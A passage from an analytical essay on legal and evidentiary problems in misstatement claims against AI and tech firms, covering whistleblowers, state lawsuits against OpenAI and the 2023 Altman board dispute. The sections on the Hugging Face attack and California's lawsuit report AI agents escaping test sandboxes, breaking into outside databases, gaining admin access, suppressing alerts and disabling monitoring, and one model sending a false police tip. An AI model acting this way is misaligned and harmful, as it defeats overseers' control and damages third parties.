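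Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's efforts and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). In saying so, Microsoft repeated the disputed claim without addressing the dispute. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to comment further. Jones could describe only how Microsoft had handled his own reports, so it is unproved whether other employees had the same experience.

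In December 2023, Jones had already posted a public letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He deleted it after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department had demanded its removal. He says the department never explained why.

### The complaint that Google broke its AI principles

The closest AI parallel to Haugen's complaints is a complaint that a former Google employee filed with the SEC in August 2025. The employee gave the agency internal documents and alleged that they contradicted policies Google had published and included in federal filings. *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (The Washington Post, February 2026) made the complaint public. The Jerusalem Post's coverage relied on The Washington Post's account of the documents, so it is not independent confirmation.

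In July 2024, Google's AI principles ruled out using its AI in relation to weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That month, its cloud division received a support request from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complainant calls a military contractor. The customer wanted Gemini, Google's AI model, to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later said the problem had resolved itself.

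Google did not deny that the exchange took place. It said staff had answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, which "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible". The Post gave prices for a Google service that tracks objects in video, and these allow a rough check:

- $200 at 15 cents a minute buys about 1,333 minutes.
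- With the first 1,000 minutes free, the total is about 2,333 minutes, or 39 hours of footage.

The customer may have used a different service at a different price. Still, 39 hours of video would be enough for a serious trial, so Google's use of the word "impossible" looks too strong. The principles also ruled out certain kinds of use, and The Post reported no exemption for small customers.

The dates strongly support the complaint's misstatement claim, because Google still had the policy in July 2024 and removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance only in February 2025. The documents also specify what the customer wanted. They are weaker evidence of what it was for, because software that recognises soldiers from the air could help to plan an attack or to guard a base. The complainant says the footage related to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for this.

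Scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth, would be even harder to prove. A support worker handled the request, and the customer copied in another Google employee, who allegedly worked on the Israeli military's account. Neither fact shows that the executives responsible for Google's federal filings knew about the request. The judge in the investors' lawsuit against Meta dismissed the claims against several executives for a similar lack of evidence.

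A customer this small cannot matter to Google's revenue either, so the employee would have to argue that investors cared about the principle or about Google's reputation. That argument has some support, because in April 2024 Google fired more than 50 workers (by the count of a group representing them) after protests over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google had said that its work for the government did not involve military workloads "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". But if CloudEx was a separate customer, that statement could be true even if everything in the complaint is also true. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation.

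### Allegations from outside the company

Outsiders can make part of a misstatement claim without an inside source if the company has published enough. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

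OpenAI said its framework required the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. The dispute was therefore mostly about the meaning of a framework that OpenAI had written itself. An insider could have helped by providing emails that showed how staff understood the rule before anyone complained. If staff had always read it as the Midas Project did, the ambiguity would be a poor excuse.

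Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, filed in June 2026, shows the limits of outsiders' evidence. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT and deceived users about its dangers (Fortune (2026)). In the complaint, his office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that the state believes it but cannot yet vouch for it. This includes the allegation about suppressed warnings, which employees are the people most likely to have seen. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users.

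### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, but the models found a way onto the internet and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (City & State PA (2026)). OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". It said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

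California alleges in its complaint that around 1,200 agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks on their own, used a message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They took roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or almost five a minute, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

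The incident also revived the argument about the Preparedness Framework. The agents had reportedly operated on their own for days, which Fortune (2026) observed would seem to meet the condition OpenAI had relied on in February. Because these were different models, the incident does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it makes it harder for the company to argue that the condition was still unmet in July.

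Pennsylvania then joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from OpenAI. In August, Alabama issued a subpoena over what its attorney general called a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the allegation that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", which combines a claim of deception with one closer to harm.

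The state accuses OpenAI of giving the public three assurances that were misleading:

- It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage.

It contrasts these with the attack and a series of similar incidents. Agents allegedly got into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. They also compromised OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator-level access to critical ones. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

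Haugen's lawyers had to argue about whether Instagram harmed anyone. California can point to an attack that OpenAI itself disclosed, and uses it both as evidence that the assurances were false and as an example of the danger. This gives California a big advantage, but the attack contradicts some of the assurances more clearly than others.

The attack is weakest as evidence against the assurance about sandboxes. A company can honestly believe a barrier is strong before a model gets through it, particularly if the model uses a flaw nobody knew about. To show that the assurance was misleading when OpenAI gave it, the state needs evidence that OpenAI already had reason to doubt the barrier. The attack is much better evidence about oversight. If OpenAI was watching its tests constantly, it should not have needed the victim to tell it about an attack that had lasted more than two days.

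The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Staff who ignored the signs knew that the oversight was failing, while staff who missed them may have sincerely believed the assurances. This difference matters less under California's Unfair Competition Law than it would under Rule 10b-5, because the state does not have to prove intent, but it could still affect the size of the penalty.

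The figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, so the company would find it hard to dispute, but it is difficult to interpret because nobody has published how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious most of the incidents were. When OpenAI learned of the incidents matters even more. If it had recorded 40 losses of control before July and kept telling the public about strict control, its statements would plainly have contradicted what it knew. If it found nearly all of them in a later review, they would show poor monitoring but not a knowing falsehood.

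### Where California's evidence comes from

Insiders play a small part in the complaint's introduction, and most of the important facts come from OpenAI itself. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress in AI will lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Their warning is a prediction about the technology and does not show what OpenAI knew about its own sandbox.

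| Allegation | Who supplied the evidence | What the state still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which told OpenAI, and OpenAI's announcement in July | Little, since OpenAI does not deny it |
| OpenAI lost control over 80 times | OpenAI, in answer to the attorney general | The date and seriousness of each incident |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's own report in October 2026 | When staff first knew |
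| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI research, published about a month later | Whether OpenAI had reached this conclusion before it gave its assurances |
| OpenAI promised continuous, robust monitoring | The Preparedness Framework | Records of the monitoring in place during the July tests |

The subpoenas have produced little so far. Bonta served one on 30 September, during a pause in OpenAI's training of its most capable models. OpenAI had announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office described the subpoena as part of an inquiry into incidents caused by OpenAI's operations and models. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few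 dozen messages to outsiders. If that description is fair, the state sued without the kind of internal emails that were so useful in the cases against Meta. It may get them through discovery or from an employee.

The lawsuit could make AI companies more reluctant to publish, as could SB 53. Bonta took some of his best material from OpenAI's reports on its monitoring problems, and a company that had published nothing would have been harder to sue. But staying silent would not have hidden the attack, because Hugging Face knew about it.

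### OpenAI's reply and the possible penalties

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company said that since July it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such behaviour (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

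These steps may count in OpenAI's favour when a judge considers what to order. They don't answer the deception claim, which is about what OpenAI told the public before the attack. Pointing out that other labs have the same problem doesn't help much either, unless OpenAI can show that people understood its assurances with that in mind. A better defence would be to produce the exact words of those assurances and argue that they described goals or released products. The state itself says that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models and removes them for experiments. OpenAI has a good reason to remove them, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, but doing so makes containment and monitoring more important.

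The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a state law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. California therefore avoids a dispute over whether OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes concerned catastrophic risk. For the nuisance claim, the state alleges a danger to critical infrastructure and the public.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. As in New Mexico, nearly everything depends on the counting:

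- One violation for each of 80 incidents: 80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000
- One false statement, counted once for each of about 39 million Californians: 39,000,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $195 billion

A judge is unlikely to impose anything close to the second figure, and the first would be trivial for OpenAI, so an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit over danger

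Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, filed a case in the same court under the same Unfair Competition Law. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and both OpenAI entities, asking for a court order rather than money. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also opens with the July attack. California accuses OpenAI of falsely reassuring the public, but the nonprofits write that the companies "have been frank" about the danger.

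The nonprofits treat the companies' warnings as true and use them as admissions. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning, in a 10 November amendment to its S-1, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, concluding that a court must stop the companies.

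For this argument, the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that building these systems is unlawful or unfair because of what might happen. They don't need a leaked document, proof of when an executive knew something, or a false statement. Their most solid evidence is the list of past incidents. Some of these involve companies other than OpenAI, which gives some support to OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

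OpenAI could cite the nonprofits' complaint in its defence against California's lawsuit. It could argue that nobody can have been misled about the risks, because its chief executive had talked about them for a decade. California anticipates part of this argument, since it says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years. The defence might work against a claim that OpenAI called AI safe. It is much less convincing on monitoring, because a general warning that AI is dangerous does not correct a specific assurance that someone is watching the tests.

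## What OpenAI's directors were told

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of not being candid with them. This misstatement claim was unusual because it concerned what Altman told a few directors in private rather than what he told the public. Former directors and executives have since described particular incidents, some under oath. No court or regulator has publicly decided whether Altman misled the board.

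### Why a board depends on its chief executive

A board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the company's biggest decisions. But most directors have other jobs and learn about the company mainly from the chief executive they supervise. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he saw fellow director Tasha McCauley at the company about as often as there were board meetings. He did not think another director, Helen Toner, came to every meeting in person, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

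OpenAI's directors were especially dependent on Altman because they ran a nonprofit. Directors of an ordinary company can notice a problem when the share price falls. OpenAI's board had to judge whether the company was developing AI for everyone's benefit, which no market price measures.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's attorney general reviewed its restructuring for over a year before deciding not to object, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a false briefing can lead to a bad decision for which no director is liable. Officers have a duty to give the board important information. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue a chief executive who had negotiated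 a merger without telling the board about a proposal to pay him much more after the deal. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so the board or a state attorney general would probably have to bring such a case.

Someone who alleges that a chief executive misled directors doesn't have to identify a share purchase or argue that the statement mattered to investors. A board can also act on much less proof than a court needs, because it may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. But it is difficult to establish what the chief executive said, because there may be no press release or transcript, only minutes, messages and the memories of those present.

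### The announcement of 17 November 2023

OpenAI had six directors that autumn: Altman, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner, the company's president Greg Brockman, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The four said in their announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work (OpenAI, 2023).

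The directors' announcement named no incident, date or subject, so Altman had no specific charge to answer and outsiders had nothing to check. Readers couldn't tell whether he had lied or left things out, or whether the problem concerned safety, money or something else. The Verge (2026) called the announcement "strikingly vague".

The directors wrote in the announcement that Altman's dismissal followed "a deliberative review process", but Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors' phrase made their work sound more thorough than it was, but it was not plainly false, since they had discussed the problem with Sutskever and asked him for evidence.

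### The specific allegations

Toner gave a fuller account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and of lying to other directors to get her removed after she published a paper critical of OpenAI.

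In video testimony for a 2026 trial, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The individual allegations matter more because a pattern is harder to test than a single incident.

| What Altman allegedly did | Whom it misled | Source | Type of proof |
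|---|---|---|---|
| Said a safety panel had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | The board | The Wall Street Journal | Approval records, which are not public |
| Said lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel | Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Murati, under oath; Sutskever's memo | Murati's first-hand memory and screenshots; hearsay from Sutskever |
| Did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch | The board | Toner | First-hand memory |
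| Did not disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | The board | Toner | First-hand memory; filings confirm the ownership |
| Lied to directors to get Toner removed | Other directors | Toner | Hearsay, unless a director who heard it confirms it |
| Gave conflicting accounts of how the company would be run | Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a researcher | Sutskever, under oath | First-hand memory |
| Lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour | Nobody, since this concerns his past conduct | Sutskever's memo | Hearsay passed on by two people |

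Toner's allegations about ChatGPT and the fund are difficult to prove because they concern what Altman did not tell the board. Minutes with no mention of the launch would support her, but Altman could have told a director by phone. Filings named Altman as the fund's owner until 2024, though OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and he had no financial interest in it. The filings show that he had something to disclose, but not whether he disclosed it.

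Sutskever might have been able to confirm that Altman lied to get Toner removed. He testified that he had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. But when a lawyer asked what they had said, he said he didn't remember the specifics.

### Safety approvals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

The allegation most like the misstatement claims against Meta concerns OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. In March 2025 Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Altman had told directors in late 2022 that the panel had approved three features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Altman's statement was specific and could be checked against records that existed when he made it.

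Neither the approval records nor the minutes are public, so outsiders have to rely on Hagey's sources. Even the records wouldn't show whether Altman knew he was wrong, since a colleague could have misinformed him. Hagey described another omission from around the same time. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and Altman and Brockman did not mention it during a six-hour board meeting. A director heard about it afterward from an employee in a hallway.

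The allegation about lawyers has the best sworn evidence. Murati testified in a video deposition that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*).

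Murati knows first-hand what Altman told her, but she may not know what the lawyers had told him, and he could have misunderstood them. Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman was supposedly reporting, is best placed to settle the matter. An email from Kwon to Altman, sent before Altman spoke to Murati, would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, which concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. In the section's heading, he accuses Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. But Sutskever got the screenshots in that section from Murati and did not speak to Kwon, so his memo and Murati's account should not count as independent evidence. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending the model to the panel, Sutskever answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He also did not know whether the model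 had gone through the panel.

The best-attested allegation against Altman is that he lied to Murati about safety. Even if he did, that doesn't show that he misled the board, which is what the directors accused him of. They could reasonably have trusted him less, though, once they heard about the lie.

### Sutskever's 52-page memo

Sutskever wrote the memo for the independent directors in 2023, after they asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He testified that he had wanted the board to fire Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

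Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, however, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not been feasible until several directors left.

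Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman "would just find a way to make them [the directors' discussions] disappear". That fear is understandable, but the secrecy meant that Altman could not correct any mistakes in the memo. Disappearing messages are also risky for an insider, whose claim about private conversations may depend on a surviving copy. Lawyers were later able to question Sutskever about this memo page by page.

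Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her information with the people it concerned. She was also his source for the claim about Y Combinator, which she attributed to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings that supposedly showed Altman retaliating against Murati for her feedback. When he was asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

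The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, including Bob McGrew, the vice president of research. Sutskever didn't know whether the directors interviewed them. By 2025 he regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", which is a sensible way to read much of the memo. According to Semafor, some directors had read memos by OpenAI staff as proof that Altman could not be trusted.

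Some of the memo came from Sutskever's own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever was a director as well as an employee, so this is close to a direct allegation that Altman misled a board member. It is still ambiguous, because a manager who tells two people different things may be lying, avoiding an argument or changing his mind. Their messages from the time might show which of these happened.

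Murati's screenshots may be better evidence than Sutskever's descriptions of them. They included texts between Altman and Brockman and her written review of Altman. According to the forum post *An OA update*, the press had reported by early 2024 that Murati had written Altman a memo about his behaviour and raised her concerns with the board. A memo to Altman would at least show that she had complained to him directly before the directors acted. But Murati was not simply Altman's opponent. While he was out of the job, he texted her asking whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

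The witnesses had competing interests. Sutskever runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but he still has a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. The financial interest and the fees gave him reasons to soften his account of Altman, yet he confirmed under oath that he had written about a pattern of lying. OpenAI's lawyer also raised Toner's links to people at Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger on the weekend after the dismissal, and that Toner seemed the most supportive director. Her support for the merger is weak evidence about her reasons for dismissing Altman, because the talks began afterwards.

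Dario Amodei's notes, which the New Yorker used alongside Sutskever's memos, describe an earlier dispute. According to Tech Brew, Amodei wanted OpenAI to promise that if a rival came closer to building advanced AI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. As OpenAI closed its 2019 deal with Microsoft, Amodei discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. The contract would confirm the veto, but showing that Altman misled the directors about it would require a record of what he told them.

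### The replies from Altman, OpenAI and its staff

Altman testified at the trial that he disagreed with the evidence depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. In that statement he denied the general accusation but gave no alternative account of his conversation with Murati.

Bret Taylor, who had become chair of OpenAI's board, and Larry Summers, another new director, answered Toner in more detail in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in months of nearly daily contact. They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, based on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a fair argument that the launch might not have seemed important enough to bring to the board, but it doesn't contradict the claim that directors learned about it from Twitter.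 The new directors' experience of Altman in 2024 is also weak evidence of how he treated their predecessors, particularly since he had just lost and regained his job over this issue.

According to Silicon UK's *US SEC Investigates If OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, 743 of 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman and Brockman returned and the board resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had announced the two men would lead a new research team there. OpenAI agreed to take Altman back on 21 November, four days after his dismissal. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay on.

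The letter is good evidence that staff wanted Altman to lead the company, but not that he was honest with the board. Few employees had attended board meetings, and the directors had not told them what he had supposedly concealed. Many also had equity that the crisis threatened. Sutskever, who also signed, explained at the trial that he was trying to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and did not say that he had stopped believing his own memo.

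### WilmerHale's review and what OpenAI published of it

Altman agreed to an internal investigation as part of the deal for his return. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it, and they interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). Both men had joined the board when Altman returned, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

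WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, so they were far better placed than any outsider to check each allegation. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and that Altman would rejoin the board (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). The company published a summary of the review that was a few paragraphs long.

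According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The last finding leaves open whether he told the directors anything untrue, because a chief executive could mislead a board in ways that justify dismissal without requiring it.

WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This may mean only that the directors had honestly described their reasons. They could still have been wrong that Altman had not been candid.

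OpenAI's summary seems to conflict with Toner's account about safety. WilmerHale found that the directors' decision was not caused by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. Both accounts could be true, since a director may worry about being given a false assurance about a safety approval without thinking the product is dangerous. The summary omits the episodes that Toner, Murati and Sutskever later described, so readers can't tell what WilmerHale concluded about them.

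It is unclear whether a full report exists. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) referred to a report that the lawyers had submitted but OpenAI had not published. According to Tech Brew, however, The New Yorker's investigation found that the review had produced no written report. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale briefed the committee several times, which would be consistent with spoken findings. If nobody wrote the findings down, a future court or regulator would have to reconstruct them from the underlying documents and interviews.

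As a result of its review, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Such a hotline would have suited someone with Murati's screenshots, if reports went to directors and not to the executives she was complaining about.

### The SEC's inquiry

The board's announcement also drew the SEC's attention. Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) reports that the agency subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023 and was examining Altman's internal communications as part of an inquiry into whether the company had misled investors. The agency sought records from current and former officials and directors, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, which summarises the original Wall Street Journal report.

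People familiar with the SEC's inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's announcement, according to OODA Loop. One of them said the agency had not identified any particular statement by Altman as misleading. A false statement to directors would not have been enough to make a case, because securities law is about what buyers and sellers of securities are told. OpenAI was arranging a sale of shares to investors around that time, so a false statement could have reached them, but the board had accused Altman only of misleading the board itself.

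The SEC has announced no charges from this inquiry. As with Haugen's complaints, that does not clear anyone, particularly since the agency often closes investigations without making accusations.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Most of the sworn evidence became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the organization's nonprofit mission. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of both men. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

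Musk's lawyers used Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). One of the lawyers, Steven Molo, told jurors in his closing argument, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win," as quoted in The Standard's *Musks failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. But on 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

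The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) showed from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline. They could have believed all of Murati's testimony and still found against Musk. The judge's remark that substantial evidence supported their finding was also about the deadline.

A verdict on the rest of the case would not have settled the board's accusation either. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the main questions were whether Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust through their dealings with Musk, whether they had broken it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. Altman's honesty mattered because he was a witness. Musk said he would appeal, but even a new trial would not require the court to decide whether Altman misled his directors.

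The lawsuit still greatly improved the evidence. Murati's allegation had previously reached the public only through other people, but she has now made it under oath. Lawyers have questioned Sutskever closely enough to separate what he saw from what he had heard. Toner described the general pattern in sworn testimony, and Altman also had to answer questions under oath about his honesty. Everything in the table remains undecided.

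### Why outsiders found these claims harder to check

Outsiders have found it harder to verify Altman's candour with OpenAI's board than to verify public statements, because they must first establish what he said. Anyone can look up what Mark Zuckerberg told Congress, but there is little public record of the exact words Altman used with the directors. Even Meta's answer to its Oversight Board gave investors a written sentence to quote, although their claim based on it failed.

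A claim made to a company's board can be easier for a director to check than a public one. Toner could ask for the safety panel's approvals and compare them with what Altman had told the board. His claim was clearer than a slogan, and whether a model had passed a safety review obviously mattered to a director. If OpenAI's minutes had recorded his assurance and included the approvals, anyone who later obtained them could have quickly repeated her check.

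The directors lost much of this advantage by not questioning more of the people involved before firing Altman. Kwon and Lightcap worked at the company and could have confirmed or corrected parts of the memo. The directors may have feared that Altman would find out, but written answers from those two would have made the accusation much harder to dismiss as a clash of personalities.

OpenAI's planned public offering could bring out some of this evidence. In 2026 the attorneys general of Montana, West Virginia and other states asked the SEC to scrutinise the company's filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. Columbia Gorge News reported that they wanted OpenAI to disclose why the board had removed Altman, what it had concluded about his candour, and which outside investments he had kept from it. Their request depends on the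 old board having made specific findings, which is doubtful given its hurried process.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May as part of a related investigation into whether nonprofits' money had gone into start-ups in ways that inflated the value of companies in which executives or directors held an interest. Investigators could answer much of that from share registers, investment agreements and records of who withdrew from a vote, without relying on anyone's memory of a conversation. If OpenAI describes the 2023 dismissal in a public registration statement, investors will be able to compare that account with Sutskever's memo and the sworn testimony.

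## How companies change what they say and what they study

A misstatement claim requires a public statement and an internal record that contradicts it, so a company can avoid such claims by changing either one. It can disclose the problem, promise less, or fix the problem so that the statement becomes true. It can also stop collecting the information, so that no internal record contradicts the statement. Outsiders may struggle to tell these responses apart.

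| What the company does | What an outsider can check | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its conduct | The same measure, taken in the same way before and after | A new safety feature that hardly anyone uses |
| Discloses the problem | Whether the warning describes what happened, and when | A warning that the problem "may" occur |
| Promises less | The old and new wording, side by side | A looser threshold under the old name |
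| Stops finding out | Studies that the company used to run and no longer does | A change in research priorities |

### Changing conduct

Anthropic has some evidence that a promise changed what it did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company turned on the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

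Outsiders can test such filters by sending dangerous requests to a public model, but this tests only the public product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic has since disclosed and that such a test would have missed.

Meta's changes are harder to assess. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, former Meta researcher Savage (2025) said that Instagram made parent education a priority only after Haugen's disclosures. Savage also said that Meta ignored children's safety in virtual reality (VR) for eight years, then demanded that parental supervision tools be ready in less than a year because regulators were pressing it.

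A Meta spokeswoman cited those tools as evidence of new protections. Jason Sattizahn, another former researcher, replied that Meta's own data showed people in VR overwhelmingly didn't use them (Sattizahn 2025, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). Both can be right, because a company can build a real tool that protects few children. Meta could settle this by regularly publishing the share of young users' accounts under supervision and a measure of the harm the tools are meant to reduce.

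### When a warning that something "may" happen is misleading

Facebook learned in 2015 that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica. For more than two years afterwards, it told investors that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed". In *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), the SEC objected to the word "may" because a company must not describe a risk as hypothetical once it has happened.

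Courts disagree about how far this principle goes. The Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) sets out three positions among the federal appeals courts:

- One court does not require companies to disclose that a risk has materialised in the past.
- Six require it if the company knows that the event will harm the business.
- The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires it even without a known threat to the business.

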